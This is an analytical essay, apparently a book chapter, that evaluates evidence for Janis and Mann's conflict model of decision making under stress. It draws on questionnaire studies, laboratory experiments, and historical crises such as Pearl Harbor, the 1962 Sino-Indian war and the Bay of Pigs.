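Akter and colleagues dropped two statements after surveying 300 students. One was about waiting a long time before starting to think about a decision. The other was a buck-passing statement, probably the one about preferring to let better-informed people decide, judging by the order of the statements. The students agreed with it strongly, giving it an average of 1.67 out of 2, but their answers had little relation to their answers to the other buck-passing statements. Versions of the questionnaire that keep the statement may therefore count sensible delegation as buck-passing.

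#### Students in six societies

The same difficulty affects comparisons between countries. *Cross-cultural differences in self-reported decision-making style and confidence* (Mann et al., 1998) compared questionnaire scores from 2,051 university students in the United States, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan. The Western students were more confident in their decision making than the East Asian students, but the two groups did not differ in vigilance. The East Asian students tended to score higher on all three scales for defective coping patterns, averaging 4.49 out of 10 for procrastination, for example, against 3.25 for the Western students. The Japanese students had the highest scores for procrastination and hypervigilance.

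Mann argued that the conflict model is relevant in both cultures. The study suggests that students in all six societies recognise themselves in these descriptions. It is less clear that the East Asian students made worse decisions, since the researchers did not observe any decisions. These students may have been more modest about their abilities, or more willing to defer to others for good reasons.

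Students are also younger than most adults, which may affect their scores. In Portugal, people aged 18 to 25 averaged 5.01 for buck-passing and older adults averaged 3.13, a wider gap than between Western and East Asian students. The two age groups did not differ in vigilance. Older people may have learned to cope better with decisions, although a survey conducted at a single time cannot separate the effect of age from differences between generations.

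### A habit or a response to one threat

The Melbourne questionnaire measures how people usually make decisions, while the conflict model describes what they do when they face a particular threat and have particular beliefs about hope and time. The man with the aneurysm may run a business, choose his holidays in ten minutes and never delegate anything important, but still leave the surgeon's letter in a drawer. He would score close to zero for procrastination and buck-passing. A student who agonises over every menu could get the maximum score for procrastination without facing any threat.

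Researchers often treat the scores as measures of personality traits. Leykin (2010), in *Decision-making styles and depressive symptomatology*, describes decision-making styles as "stable, trait-like patterns" that make some behaviour more likely across many situations. *Commonalities and differences in trait-like, risky, and utilitarian decision-making styles*, a 2026 study of people who had been dependent on heroin and their siblings, uses the Melbourne scales to measure decision making "at the level of personality traits". Aluja and colleagues compared the Melbourne scales with another questionnaire about habitual styles. The Melbourne procrastination and buck-passing scales correlated 0.60 and 0.52 with that questionnaire's avoidant scale, so they seem to measure much the same habit.

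A habit of avoiding decisions may have little to do with losing hope about a particular decision. Leykin surveyed 162 people, most of whom had been diagnosed with depression at some time, using a new questionnaire based partly on statements from the Flinders questionnaire. The correlation between avoiding decisions and the severity of depression was about 0.6. Since depression can make people both hopeless and indecisive, finding that pessimistic people avoid decisions would not be enough to confirm Janis and Mann's claim that losing hope of a good solution leads to avoidance.

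There is also little evidence that the scores predict how people respond to danger. Balada and colleagues showed volunteers pictures of a person in more or less dangerous situations and asked them to judge whether each situation was safe. They measured blood oxygen at the front of the brain and found no notable relation between these measurements and the Melbourne scores. As they point out, the task was not stressful, so it did not create the conditions the questionnaire was designed for.

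To study avoidance of one threat, researchers would need to reword the statements to refer to it. They could ask the man whether he has put off answering the hospital since the letter came, whether he still opens its letters, and whether he thinks another surgeon might offer something safer. They would have to ask more than once to see whether his avoidance increases after he loses hope. His Melbourne scores would still be useful as a baseline, because Janis and Mann accepted that personality affects how people cope. If he avoids this decision much more than decisions in general, something about the situation is probably responsible.

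## Whether stress changes decisions as the model says

To find out how stress affects a particular decision, researchers need to compare people under more and less stress who are making that kind of decision or have recently made one. Janis and Mann acknowledged in 1977 that nobody had yet designed a study as a decisive test of their model. Nine years later, Tait found that other authors had cited their book more than 200 times, but only one study had tried to test the model.

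### Residents near Mount St Helens

Perry, Lindell and Greene (1982), in *Threat Perception and Public Response to Volcano Hazard*, interviewed 230 residents of seven communities near Mount St Helens in Washington State. The volcano had become active in March 1980 after 123 quiet years, and the governor had declared a state of emergency. According to Tait, the researchers compared residents at three distances from the volcano. They expected those living closest to perceive the most risk and so be the least likely to carry on as before.

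However, residents at all three distances perceived about the same risk. The researchers still concluded that the results supported the model, because nearly everyone seemed to perceive a high risk and to be looking for information. Tait rightly rejects this conclusion. The hypothesis was that people who see a serious risk search more than people who do not, but the study had no group that considered the risk minor. Its results are compatible with the conflict model, but also with the simpler idea that anyone who lives near a smoking volcano follows the news about it.

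Perry and colleagues suggest that perceptions varied so little because officials had given out a lot of information in a short time, which made people alert to the danger. Interviewing residents earlier might not have found much more variation. LibreTexts' *Risk Perception and Warning of the Mt. St. Helens Eruption* reports that even before March, most people in nearby communities knew that the mountain was a volcano and could name a specific threat it posed.

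The study also defined vigilance as seeking a lot of information, which is only one of Janis and Mann's seven requirements. A hypervigilant resident who repeatedly phoned the sheriff's office would therefore have counted as vigilant.

### Executives choosing where to build

The data in Tait's own study varied more. In the autumn of 1984, she sent questionnaires to executives of about 950 manufacturing companies in Michigan, and 438 replied. Of these, 263 worked for companies that had recently opened or expanded a plant, or were about to. About half of the 263 were presidents or chief executives.

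She measured stress by adding up each executive's answers to four questions, which asked how much stress and time pressure the executive had felt and how risky and important such decisions are. She then divided the executives into three groups of similar size and compared them on four measures of vigilance. The last two measures in the table use a scale from 1 (never, or none) to 5 (always, or all).

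| Average for each group | Low stress | Moderate stress | High stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites considered | 3.17 | 3.67 | 2.92 |
| Number of site features researched | 10.83 | 12.33 | 9.76 |
| How often they estimated the risks of each site | 3.49 | 3.81 | 4.10 |
| How many known sites they re-examined before choosing | 2.60 | 2.69 | 3.34 |

The inverted U requires the middle column to have the highest figure. The first two measures fit this pattern, but the differences are small compared with how much individual executives varied. For the number of sites, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time, and the result for site features was weaker still. The other two measures increased steadily with stress, and those increases are much less likely to be due to chance.

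Tait warns against relying on any of these results. She ran 24 significance tests and counted anything below the 10 percent level as at least weakly significant. She would expect two or three such results by chance, and she got five. If the tests had been independent, five or more would occur by chance about one time in twelve. But her warning applies mainly to the curve, since the two steady increases were each significant at the 1 percent level.

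Those increases still do not show that stress improves deliberation. Two of the four stress questions were about risk and importance, and even calm executives have good reason to re-examine the sites for a decision they consider important. Tait also points out that more re-examination is not always better. A very anxious executive may keep going back over clearly unsuitable sites, which only delays the decision.

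The executives were also recalling decisions they had made up to five years earlier. Those whose new plants had done badly may have remembered more stress than they had felt at the time.

#### What else the survey found

Tait found that vigilance was not a single quality, and she regards this as her main theoretical contribution. Answers to the four vigilance questions had correlations of only 0.08 to 0.24 with one another, so an executive who considered many sites was not much more likely than others to have estimated the risks of each. These weak correlations are a problem for any study that uses a total score to sort people into vigilant and non-vigilant groups.

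Vigilant executives were no more satisfied with their decisions than other executives were, although Janis and Mann had predicted they would be. This is weak evidence against the model, because a new plant can take years to pay for itself, and its success may depend more on the national economy than on its location.

The survey also found no sign of bolstering. Tait had expected executives' ratings of the two locations to agree less with the published figures when stress was high than when it was moderate. But agreement was close to zero at every level of stress, with an average correlation of 0.05. Because even the calm executives' ratings didn't follow the published figures, the measure could not have detected distortion among the stressed ones.

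Tait dropped the question most relevant to defensive avoidance. She had asked the executives how confident they were at the outset that they could find an optimal solution, and had intended to count a lack of confidence as a sign of stress. But the answers barely correlated with those to the other four stress questions (−0.10 to 0.01).

This counts against her view that the answers to the flow chart's questions determine how much stress a person feels, since executives with little hope of a good solution should have been more stressed if she were right. It fits better with the chart itself, where hope is a separate question. Tait did not report whether the executives who lacked confidence also searched less, which would have been useful to know.

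### Choosing before seeing all the options

Experiments can avoid the problem of faulty memory. In 1987, the psychologist Giora Keinan gave 101 undergraduates decision problems to solve on a computer. The problems were multiple-choice analogies, such as "hand is to glove as foot is to what?" Some students worked under the threat of an electric shock they could control, some under a threat they could not control, and the rest under no threat.

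The threatened students were more likely to choose an answer before considering all the options, and they went through the options less systematically. Being able to control the threat made no difference. The way students scanned the options was also related to how many problems they got right, so their hurried search probably lowered their scores.

This looks like hypervigilance, but in the flow chart people become hypervigilant when they believe they have too little time, and the students had no time limit. Perhaps the threatened students hurried because they wanted the session to end, in which case fear can make people feel rushed even without a time limit. The alternative is that the chart is wrong and hypervigilance does not require a shortage of time.

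The experiment also didn't involve decisional conflict, because none of the answers was dangerous and people don't feel torn between words like "sock" and "hat". Keinan's result therefore supports a more general claim than Janis and Mann's, namely that fear from any source makes people search badly. If this is right, the man with the aneurysm might choose his car insurance carelessly in the week the surgeon's letter arrives.

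The experiment also had too few levels of stress to test the inverted U, which requires at least three. The result fits the model if the threat of a shock counts as severe stress, but contradicts it if the threat counts as moderate stress, because the threatened students should then have searched better than the calm ones.

Klein and Baradell (1993), in *Relationship of life stress and body consciousness to hypervigilant decision making*, gave Keinan's task to 61 students but did not threaten them. They measured the stress of unpleasant events in the students' lives, their current anxiety, and how much attention they generally paid to bodily sensations. The more anxious students performed worse. Stressful life events had little relation to performance among students who paid little attention to these sensations, so the same events do not seem to affect everyone's decisions equally.

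These results agree with Keinan's, but they are correlations, so students who are bad at analogies may become anxious because they are doing badly. The finding on anxiety also shows no peak at moderate levels.

### When a quick procedure works better

Keinan treated an incomplete search as a fault, which is reasonable when people have plenty of time and one answer is correct. Johnston, Driskell and Salas argued in 1997 that it can be an advantage. They had people identify unknown craft under time pressure in a realistic naval task. Some followed a "vigilant" procedure, systematically going through all the information and reviewing it before deciding. Others followed a quicker "hypervigilant" procedure, looking at selected information and deciding without a full review, and they did better.

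If hypervigilance can work better than vigilance, Janis and Mann ranked the patterns wrongly, at least for some tasks. Their defenders can reply that the quicker procedure was not hypervigilance as Janis and Mann described it. Someone who calmly checks the two most informative readings and moves on is simplifying the task methodically, whereas the couple who drove off without the father's oxygen had no method.

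Yates, Klatzky and Young, in *Cognitive Performance Under Stress*, support this defence by distinguishing strategic from reactive responses to stress. In a strategic response, people deliberately change how they decide, for example by considering only the most important features of each option because they know they cannot consider them all. Yates and colleagues give Janis and Mann's hypervigilance as an example of a reactive response, which happens involuntarily.

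People seem to simplify knowingly when time is short. In a 1980 experiment that Tait describes, Jay Christensen-Szalanski gave business students either five or 45 minutes to analyse a case. Those with five minutes were much more likely to say they would have preferred a more complex method. They had apparently judged what they could manage in the time, which people in a panic would find hard to do.

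Rewards might help distinguish the two responses. Yates and colleagues suggest that incentives can change strategic responses but have little effect on reactive ones, which people can change only through long practice. If Keinan had offered his threatened students a large bonus for looking at every answer, those who were hurrying to finish would probably have slowed down, while those who had lost control would have kept jumping between answers.

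The defence succeeds, but it weakens another part of the model, Janis and Mann's seven requirements. Orderly simplification fails several of them, just as panic does. If simplification can still produce better decisions than a full search, the requirements are not a good standard for every decision.

Janis and Mann could reply that they only asked people to do the best they can, and that a vigilant person with one minute would plan a one-minute search. But they did not explain how to trade off one requirement against another when time is short. Tait lists this among the model's unanswered questions.

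#### How experts decide in the field

Research on experienced people at work gives more reason to doubt that a full search is always best. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) collects studies of how people decide in realistic settings. In one chapter, Lee Roy Beach and Raanan Lipshitz argue that classical decision theory is the wrong standard for most human decisions.

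Gary Klein, one of the book's editors, is known for his research on fire commanders, which found that they rarely compare options. An experienced commander recognises a fire as one of a familiar kind, thinks of an action that usually works, and imagines carrying it out in the building that is on fire. If she sees no serious problem, she gives the order. Otherwise, she looks for another option.

A fire commander who takes the first idea that comes to mind has considered one option and may have searched for very little information, so she would score badly on Janis and Mann's list. Her decision is good because she has already seen hundreds of fires, whereas a new recruit who did the same would be guessing.

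Like the recruit, the man with the aneurysm has no experience that could replace a careful search, because he will make this decision only once in his life. His surgeon, however, may do best to act on her first idea if the artery bursts during the operation. The ranking of the patterns is therefore more plausible for people facing an unfamiliar decision with time to think than for experts in an emergency.

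Stress may even improve trained people's decisions. In an experiment reported in *Can certain types of decision making be enhanced by stress?*, police officers went through a stressful experience and then quickly decided whether to shoot armed and unarmed men in a computer simulation. Officers with larger increases in cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress, made fewer errors. The difference was clearest for armed black men, who are stereotyped as especially threatening, so it may partly reflect a readiness to see danger where the officers expected it.

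A longer search also helps with some kinds of uncertainty more than others. *Coping with Uncertainty* analysed 102 people's accounts of their own decisions and distinguished three kinds: not understanding the situation, lacking information, and having options that are hard to tell apart. More searching helps people who lack information, but it may do little for someone who has all the facts about two equally bad options.

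### Whether anyone can test the theory

Tait concluded that the theory might be untestable. She objected that the four defective patterns are similar, and raised other objections that apply to experiments as well as surveys.

#### Severe stress is hard to study

Janis and Mann's most distinctive claims concern severe stress, and researchers cannot ethically terrify people to see how they choose. Yates and colleagues compare losing a 50-cent bonus with losing a daughter by choosing the wrong treatment. A participant can treat the first decision as a puzzle, and Mann speculated in 1992 that people make the second kind in a fundamentally different way. Consent forms also tell participants what to expect, whereas many real emergencies are stressful partly because they are a surprise. Most experiments end within hours, but a patient may be frightened for months.

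Surveys have a different problem because, according to the theory, people under stress distort information and justify themselves. Janis and Mann would therefore have reason to distrust what those people report. Tait thought this left only case studies, in which researchers can easily find what they expect.

Aldag's doubt that the model applies outside extreme situations is related to this difficulty. He thought executives never feel enough stress for their decision making to break down. The steady increases in Tait's survey seem to support him. But a defender of the model can say that her executives were all on the rising side of the curve, where Aldag's prediction is the same as Janis and Mann's.

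Tait's scale cannot show whether severe stress changes decisions as the model says, because an executive who reported "extreme" stress was probably comparing the decision with other business decisions. On a scale that ran from choosing breakfast to escaping a burning building, all 263 executives might have been close together in the middle. If so, the survey does not refute the model, but the model's predictions about severe stress would have little relevance to most companies.

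The ethical objection to creating danger is serious, but researchers can study people who are already in danger, as Janis did with surgical patients, and can offer help instead of adding stress. Yates and colleagues point to experiments in which surgical patients learned ways to manage the stress of their coming operations. A hospital could similarly offer half of its frightened patients an extra consultation with a specialist, then record which patients kept asking questions about their options.

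Researchers can also ask about beliefs before people start to justify what they did. In *Coping with stressful decisions*, participants described a romantic decision and a school-related decision they were facing, and rated how threatening each was and how well they thought they could handle it. Three weeks later, they reported what they had done. Their confidence in handling the decision influenced how they coped. These decisions were much less frightening than surgery, but the same method would work with patients.

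#### Stress may be the result

Tait also questioned the direction of causation. Janis and Mann held that severe stress makes people search badly, but having too much to consider can also cause stress. Tait cited a 1982 experiment by Weiss in which managers analysed public policy cases and reported more strain when the cases involved more options. The number of options did not affect how much information they sought or how well they justified their solutions, so the strain did little harm in that experiment.

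Having too few options can also cause stress. Tait's highly stressed executives considered the fewest sites. Janis and Mann would attribute this to stress, but some of the executives may have been stressed because only two sites were suitable. Medicine likewise offers the man with the aneurysm only two options. Janis and Mann themselves held that bad options cause stress, so the number of options people considered is a poor measure of how well they searched unless the researcher also knows how many were available.

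Experiments such as Keinan's avoid this difficulty because all participants get the same options and the researcher decides who is under threat. They are better evidence on whether stress affects searching, although the stress they create is milder.

### Newer evidence on stress and searching

In *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity* (2025), Doroc, Yadav and Murawski tested 42 people, mostly university students, on two days. On one day, the participants gave a speech applying for their dream job and counted backwards from 2,047 in steps of 17 while two supposed experts watched. On the other day, they talked about their hobbies and did easier sums with nobody watching.

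After each of these sessions, they had to solve 72 problems. Each showed eight items with different weights and values, and asked whether any combination of them was worth at least a target amount without exceeding a weight limit. If item *i* has weight *wᵢ* and value *vᵢ*, the question is whether some set of items satisfies both

Σwᵢ ≤ weight limit and Σvᵢ ≥ target value.

Participants had up to 40 seconds per problem and earned money for each correct answer. Every problem had an answer that was correct whatever the participant's preferences, unlike a choice between jobs or treatments.

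The main analysis covered the 27 people whose cortisol clearly increased after the stressful session. Larger increases went with slightly lower accuracy, about 1.7 percentage points for each standard deviation. The difference was 4.5 points on problems where people used the full 40 seconds. On the others it was 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers explain in Pursuit's *Stressed and rushed?* that stress had little or no effect on decisions unless time was also short.

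This agrees with the model's claim that severe stress and a shortage of time are a particularly bad combination. But the researchers noticed the role of time only after collecting the data, and they did not assign people different amounts of time.

The participants in the 2025 experiment also did not rush to an answer as Keinan's students had. Those with larger cortisol increases were more likely to use all their time. Keinan's students may have rushed because they were still under threat while they worked, and finishing quickly offered an escape. The 2025 participants had already given their speech, so they had no threat to escape.

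Under stress and time pressure, participants also became more likely to answer that no combination would work. On solvable problems, stressed participants who ran out of time answered only 57 percent correctly, not much better than guessing. Janis and Mann might interpret this as a small-scale loss of hope, but "no" is also a natural answer for someone who has looked for 40 seconds and found nothing.

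In the eye-tracking data, people under stress looked at slightly more items but spent less time on each look. Doroc and colleagues call this evidence tentative, partly because they had to discard many recordings. By contrast, Wichary, Mata and Rieskamp (2015) report in *Decision making under stress* that people under stress limited how much information they looked for. They leave open whether this made the participants' decisions worse, since ignoring less useful information can save effort with little harm to the result.

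Stress therefore does not always shorten a search. It may lead people to stop early, take in less information, or search more widely without concentrating on anything. Nor does it make people generally impatient. The meta-analysis *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* found no effect of stress on people's preference for a small sum of money now over a larger one later.

### Which claims survive

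The best-supported claim is that stress can make people search less carefully, especially when time is short. The effects in experiments are modest and may not occur in trained people. Researchers do not know how much larger they would be in real danger.

The claim that people decide best under moderate stress has much less support. Apart from Michael Brecher's study of Israeli crises, the direct evidence for a peak is the weak result on how many factory sites executives considered. The amount of stress may also matter less than what people think they can do about it. *Decisions Under Distress* distinguishes a "challenge" state, in which people find a situation demanding but believe they can cope, from a "threat" state, in which the demands seem too great for them. Two equally stressed patients could be in different states. This distinction is close to Janis and Mann's condition that moderately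 stressed people must also expect to find a satisfactory solution.

The ranking of vigilance above the other patterns holds up best when a decision is important and unfamiliar and there is time to think. Experts may not need a full search, and when time is very limited, a full search can lead to a worse decision than an orderly shortcut.

These tests provide little evidence about defensive avoidance. Keinan's students and the participants in the 2025 experiment had to keep answering problems, so they had little chance to put the decision off or hand it to someone else. Almost all of Tait's executives had reached a decision by the time she wrote to them. The 263 would not have included a company president who had avoided the question for years and never opened a plant.

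Experiments that do let people look away have found less avoidance than one might expect. In *Coping with Impending Stress*, people under threat of a shock could listen for warning signals or listen to music, much as in Averill and Rosenn's experiment. Most preferred to listen for the signals, particularly when they could avoid the shock, and some of this preference remained when they could not. Those who monitored the signals reported more arousal and showed more in physical measurements. This supports Janis and Mann's assumption that attending to a threat is unpleasant, but most people were willing to put up with it.

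Stress alone does not seem to make people avoid information either. In *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress*, Bode, Jiwa and colleagues (2023) let people pay to learn the result of a coin-flip lottery early, although knowing it could not change what they won. Stress did not change how much they would pay. But every result was a win, so nobody had any bad news to avoid.

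## Defensive avoidance in government crises

Officials warned of war have real bad news to avoid, and they can often postpone a response or leave it to another department. Janis and Mann took several of their examples of defensive avoidance from such cases. The danger in these cases was more severe than in any experiment, but researchers must infer what the leaders believed from documents and later testimony.

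The conflict model describes one person's beliefs and feelings, so it cannot apply directly to a government. Some researchers apply it to an individual with the authority to decide, such as an admiral or a prime minister. Others apply it to a small group of advisers who meet often enough to affect one another's judgement. It makes little sense for a whole bureaucracy, where a warning may go unanswered because it went to the wrong official and nobody felt threatened by it.

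Buck-passing is particularly easy to misread in an organisation. In 1941, General Walter Short, the army's commander in Hawaii, relied on the navy to fly long-range patrols but apparently never asked whether it was doing so. The Department of Defense's *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (1995) reviewed the responsibility of Short and his naval counterpart for the disaster at Pearl Harbor. It explains that the navy had taken over these patrols early in 1941, and that the two commanders thought it improper to inquire into each other's business. Short probably thought the decision had never been his, although he may look as if he was passing it to the navy.

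### Admiral Kimmel before Pearl Harbor

Janis and Mann's best-known military example is Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor. In their account, Kimmel was preparing for a long war with Japan in the summer of 1941. He gave priority to training inexperienced crews and supplying American outposts closer to Japan. He knew that being unprepared was dangerous and that preparing had drawbacks, but he expected to find a workable plan and have time to carry it out. Janis and Mann therefore regard his planning at this stage as vigilant, but they argue that he then clung to the plan as the warnings grew more serious.

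On 27 November, Washington sent Kimmel a message labelled a "war warning", telling him that negotiations with Japan had stalled and that Japan might attack at any moment, and ordering a "defensive deployment". The warnings sent to Hawaii that day listed likely targets in the Philippines and South-East Asia. On 2 December, Kimmel learned that American intelligence had lost track of several Japanese aircraft carriers, whose radio signals nobody had detected for more than two weeks. He asked his intelligence officer whether they could be rounding Diamond Head, a headland a few miles from the harbour, without anyone knowing. The next day, he heard that Japanese diplomats had orders to destroy their codes, but he saw no sign in this of an attack on Hawaii.

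All of Kimmel's options had drawbacks. He believed that proper air reconnaissance required a sustained search in every direction around Hawaii, and he did not have enough planes for it. A full alert would have interrupted training and tired the crews. Moving several dozen warships out through the narrow channel and into fighting positions would have taken hours, and at sea they would have used fuel and been exposed to submarines. But an air attack could catch them in port, and the U.S. Navy's history of the attack notes that he was well aware of this danger. He kept the ships in port with their bows towards the entrance, continued to patrol for submarines, and sent planes and submarines to Wake and Midway islands.

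In Janis and Mann's account, Kimmel told two of his staff on the afternoon of 6 December that he was worried about the fleet's safety. One replied that the Japanese could not attack Hawaii in force with so many ships committed in Asia. The other assured him that the existing precautions were enough. Kimmel put his worries aside and went out to dinner. Japanese aircraft attacked the next morning, and 2,403 Americans died.

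Janis and Mann infer that Kimmel saw serious risks in both keeping and abandoning his plan, and had no hope of finding a better one with the forces he had. He and his staff therefore bolstered the plan by giving one another reasons to think Pearl Harbor was safe.

#### How well the case fits

Kimmel's worry on 6 December is the best evidence for this interpretation. If he had seen no serious risk in carrying on, the model would class him under unconflicted adherence, and he would have needed no reassurance. He also seems to have overlooked intermediate options, as Janis and Mann would expect of someone who had stopped searching. The Department of Defense points out that, short of ideal reconnaissance, he could have used cruisers and destroyers as lookouts.

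There is less evidence that Kimmel avoided reminders of the danger. According to *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*, part of a wartime navy inquiry, the fleet's intelligence officer briefed him daily on the location and movements of Japanese naval forces. Kimmel's question about Diamond Head also shows that he could imagine the carriers near Hawaii, although he may have asked it as a joke.

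His reassurances may have been mistaken without being defensive. The U.S. Naval Institute recounts that on 6 December a journalist asked him whether Japan would attack the United States. He replied that he did not think "they'd be such damned fools", because Japan would then risk fighting the Soviet Union as well. His answer could be bolstering, but it is also a strategic argument that many informed people would have accepted. An admiral is also unlikely to tell a newspaper that he fears for his fleet.

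Kimmel's successor, Chester Nimitz, reviewed Kimmel's plan for defending ships in port against air attack and kept all of it. Nimitz had no earlier decision to justify, so this suggests that the plan was not a product of distorted thinking. However, the plan covered what the ships would do once aircraft arrived, whereas Janis and Mann mainly criticize Kimmel for doing too little to find out whether aircraft were coming.

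The inference depends most on Kimmel's loss of hope, and the evidence for that is indirect. He had asked Washington for more aircraft and men, and the refusals may have convinced him that nothing better was available. They may equally have left him thinking that he had made the best use of what he had. The second belief would also have led him to keep his plan, but it is not defensive avoidance.

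### Lebow on leaders who could not back down

Richard Ned Lebow's *Between Peace and War* (1981, reissued in 2020 with three new chapters) applies the conflict model to leaders who provoked the crisis themselves, rather than waiting for another country to act, as Kimmel was. Lebow was especially interested in brinkmanship, in which one government challenges an important commitment of another and expects it to back down.

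According to deterrence theory, leaders issue such challenges when the adversary looks weak or irresolute. Lebow found that they often went ahead without good evidence of this, because they faced a political or strategic problem that only a successful challenge seemed likely to solve. They found both inaction and war unacceptable and had no acceptable alternative, so they persuaded themselves that the adversary would not fight. In Janis and Mann's terms, they bolstered the challenge by minimising its main risk.

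#### India's border dispute with China

One of Lebow's cases is the 1962 war between India and China. The two countries disputed a stretch of mountains in the east and a high desert further west called Aksai Chin, through which China had built a road. In 1959, border clashes killed several Indians, and Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru had to admit to parliament that he had known about the road. The press and the opposition demanded that he recover the territory.

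The Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, visited Delhi in 1960 and indicated that China might accept India's claim in the east if India accepted China's in the west. Nehru refused. Such a bargain would have badly damaged his public support, but the Indian army was too weak to drive the Chinese out.

In November 1961, his government adopted the "forward policy", which seemed to avoid both difficulties. Small groups of soldiers would set up posts in the disputed areas, sometimes behind Chinese positions, and gradually establish India's claim. The policy depended on China not attacking the posts, and India's intelligence chief advised that China would not.

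In July 1962, Chinese troops surrounded an Indian post in the Galwan valley but held their fire. Officials in Delhi took this as proof that the policy of setting up such posts worked. The general commanding the western sector warned in August that his posts could not survive an attack, but the government kept setting up more.

In September, Chinese soldiers crossed the Thag La ridge in the east, and the government ordered the army to evict them. The corps commander objected that he lacked the men and supplies. His superiors gave the operation to another general, who was close to Nehru. On 10 October, Chinese troops attacked an advance party near the ridge. Two days later, Nehru told reporters that the army had instructions to clear Indian territory. On 20 October, China attacked on both fronts and quickly overran the Indian positions.

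Lebow argues that Nehru and his advisers discounted the warnings because believing them would have been too politically damaging. The transfer of the operation from a general who objected to it to one who was more willing fits this explanation well. So does the government's reaction to the events of 10 October, when China did what Indian policymakers had assumed it would not do.

The earlier decisions are easier to explain without avoidance. A policymaker with no emotional stake could also have concluded from the siege in July that China wanted to avoid a fight. In *India and the China Crisis*, Steven Hoffmann draws on interviews with Indian officials and officers, and asks why each country failed to understand the other's strategy and its psychology about the frontier. China misread India too, and Nehru's domestic difficulties cannot explain that. Ordinary misunderstanding may therefore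 explain much of what happened in 1962, though avoidance becomes a more likely explanation in the final weeks.

The case also complicates the idea of losing hope of a better option. Zhou's offer was arguably better than either war or indefinite stalemate, and Nehru knew about it. He had lost hope only in the sense that he could not find a better option his public would accept.

### Groupthink as shared avoidance

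Nehru and Kimmel both had advisers who made it easier to believe what they wanted. Janis studied this influence as groupthink, a term William H. Whyte coined in 1952. In groupthink, members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop examining the policy they are agreeing on. Janis and Mann treated groupthink as a collective form of defensive avoidance. In an early draft of *Groupthink*, Janis gives the Bay of Pigs and the unpreparedness at Pearl Harbor as examples.

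In April 1961, President John F. Kennedy let the CIA land about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to start an uprising against Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. Kennedy's advisers had taken comfort in thinking that the exiles could escape to the Escambray Mountains if the landing failed. A map would have shown them about 80 miles of swamp and jungle between the beach and the mountains.

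A person who bolsters a decision alone has to come up with the reasons and believe them, but members of a group can give one another reasons and reassurance. One adviser says that the exiles can escape to the mountains, and a second, who has private doubts, stays silent because everyone else seems satisfied. The first takes the silence as agreement and becomes more confident, which makes it harder for a third to object. Janis also described "mindguards", who keep disturbing opinions away from the group. When the historian Arthur Schlesinger opposed the invasion, the president's brother Robert took him aside and told him not to press the matter.

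Chapman (2006), in *Anxiety and defective decision making*, develops the link between groupthink and individual avoidance. She argues that an alarming decision gives group members an unspoken motive to reduce their anxiety, which they do through familiar psychological defences. She interprets each symptom of groupthink as one of these defences. Her argument is theoretical and does not test whether anxious groups develop more symptoms than calm ones.

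Advisers may also keep their doubts to themselves because they want promotion or think the president has already decided. In 1998, Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs using newer evidence and concluded that Kennedy's political calculations explained more than groupthink did. Cancelling the operation would have made the new president look weak on communism. Kennedy may have experienced this as the kind of unbearable dilemma Lebow describes, or he may have made an unemotional judgement about votes.

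#### What later research supports

In a 1977 laboratory experiment, Matie Flowers gave small teams a problem to discuss and varied how well the members knew one another and whether the leader encouraged other opinions. Teams with an open leader proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. The members' closeness made no reliable difference, although Janis had considered it essential.

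Studies of real governments also find that leadership and procedure matter. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), by Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow, examined 19 Cold War crises and identified five conditions that preceded errors in handling information:

- leaders who had no tradition of impartiality;
- no tradition of methodical procedures;
- an inflated opinion of the group;
- closed-mindedness;
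- pressure towards uniformity.

The first two are the most informative, because a researcher can in principle establish them before a crisis begins. Janis had listed the other three as symptoms of groupthink, and a closed-minded group can be expected to handle information badly.

The five do not include stress or hopelessness. Janis had included stress from an outside threat, combined with little hope of a better solution than the leader's, in the 1982 version of his theory. This is essentially the condition for defensive avoidance applied to a group. Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, studied a further 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993. They found that situational variables had very little effect on how well groups processed information, and that group structure was related to how decisions turned out.

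This supports the part of groupthink about how groups are run more than the part about fear. A defender of Janis could reply that nearly all major foreign policy decisions are stressful, so the sample contained too few calm cases to show an effect. Leaders also react differently to similar pressure. Renshon and Renshon (2008), in *The Theory and Practice of Foreign Policy Decision Making*, cite a study in which the Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko was the only leader examined who showed more complex thinking in a crisis. If stress improves some leaders' thinking and impairs others', its average effect could be small even if its effect on individuals is large.

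### Measuring deliberation across crises

Case studies of famous failures cannot show whether poor deliberation leads to worse results, because they leave out leaders who deliberated badly but succeeded by luck. Several researchers have therefore compared crises systematically.

#### Israel in 1967 and 1973

Michael Brecher (1979) compared Israel's decisions before and during the wars of 1967 and 1973. He divided each crisis into periods of rising, peak and falling stress, based on leaders' perceptions of the threat to basic values, the time available and the likelihood of war. He traced how leaders sought information, whom they consulted and how they considered their options in each period. His results gave some support to the inverted U, as leaders examined their options most carefully at moderate stress.

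The comparison covers only two crises in one country, and the time available for decisions changed between periods along with stress. In 1967, the Israeli cabinet had about three weeks between Egypt's first troop movements into Sinai and its own decision to attack. On the morning of 6 October 1973, ministers had only hours to decide on mobilisation and a pre-emptive strike. Lack of time alone may explain why leaders consider fewer options when they have only a few hours.

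The belief that time is short can have a similar effect. Renshon and Renshon describe a 1993 experiment by Mann and Tan in which two groups had the same amount of time for a task, but the researchers told one group it would have to hurry. That group proposed fewer options and thought less about their consequences. The result supports including a question about time in the flow chart. It also means a historian needs to know what ministers thought their deadline was.

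#### Nineteen American crises

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, asked whether American presidents got worse results when they deliberated badly. They used historical accounts of 19 crises between 1945 and 1975 to look for seven symptoms of defective decision making, which are failures to meet Janis and Mann's seven requirements for vigilance. They judged the procedure in each crisis by the number of symptoms, with more symptoms meaning a worse procedure. Outside experts separately rated how each outcome had affected America's vital interests and the level of international conflict.

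Crises with more symptoms tended to end worse on both measures. The correlations were roughly 0.6, which is strong for research of this kind. But with only 19 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.6 runs from about 0.2 to 0.8, so the relation could be anything from weak to very strong.

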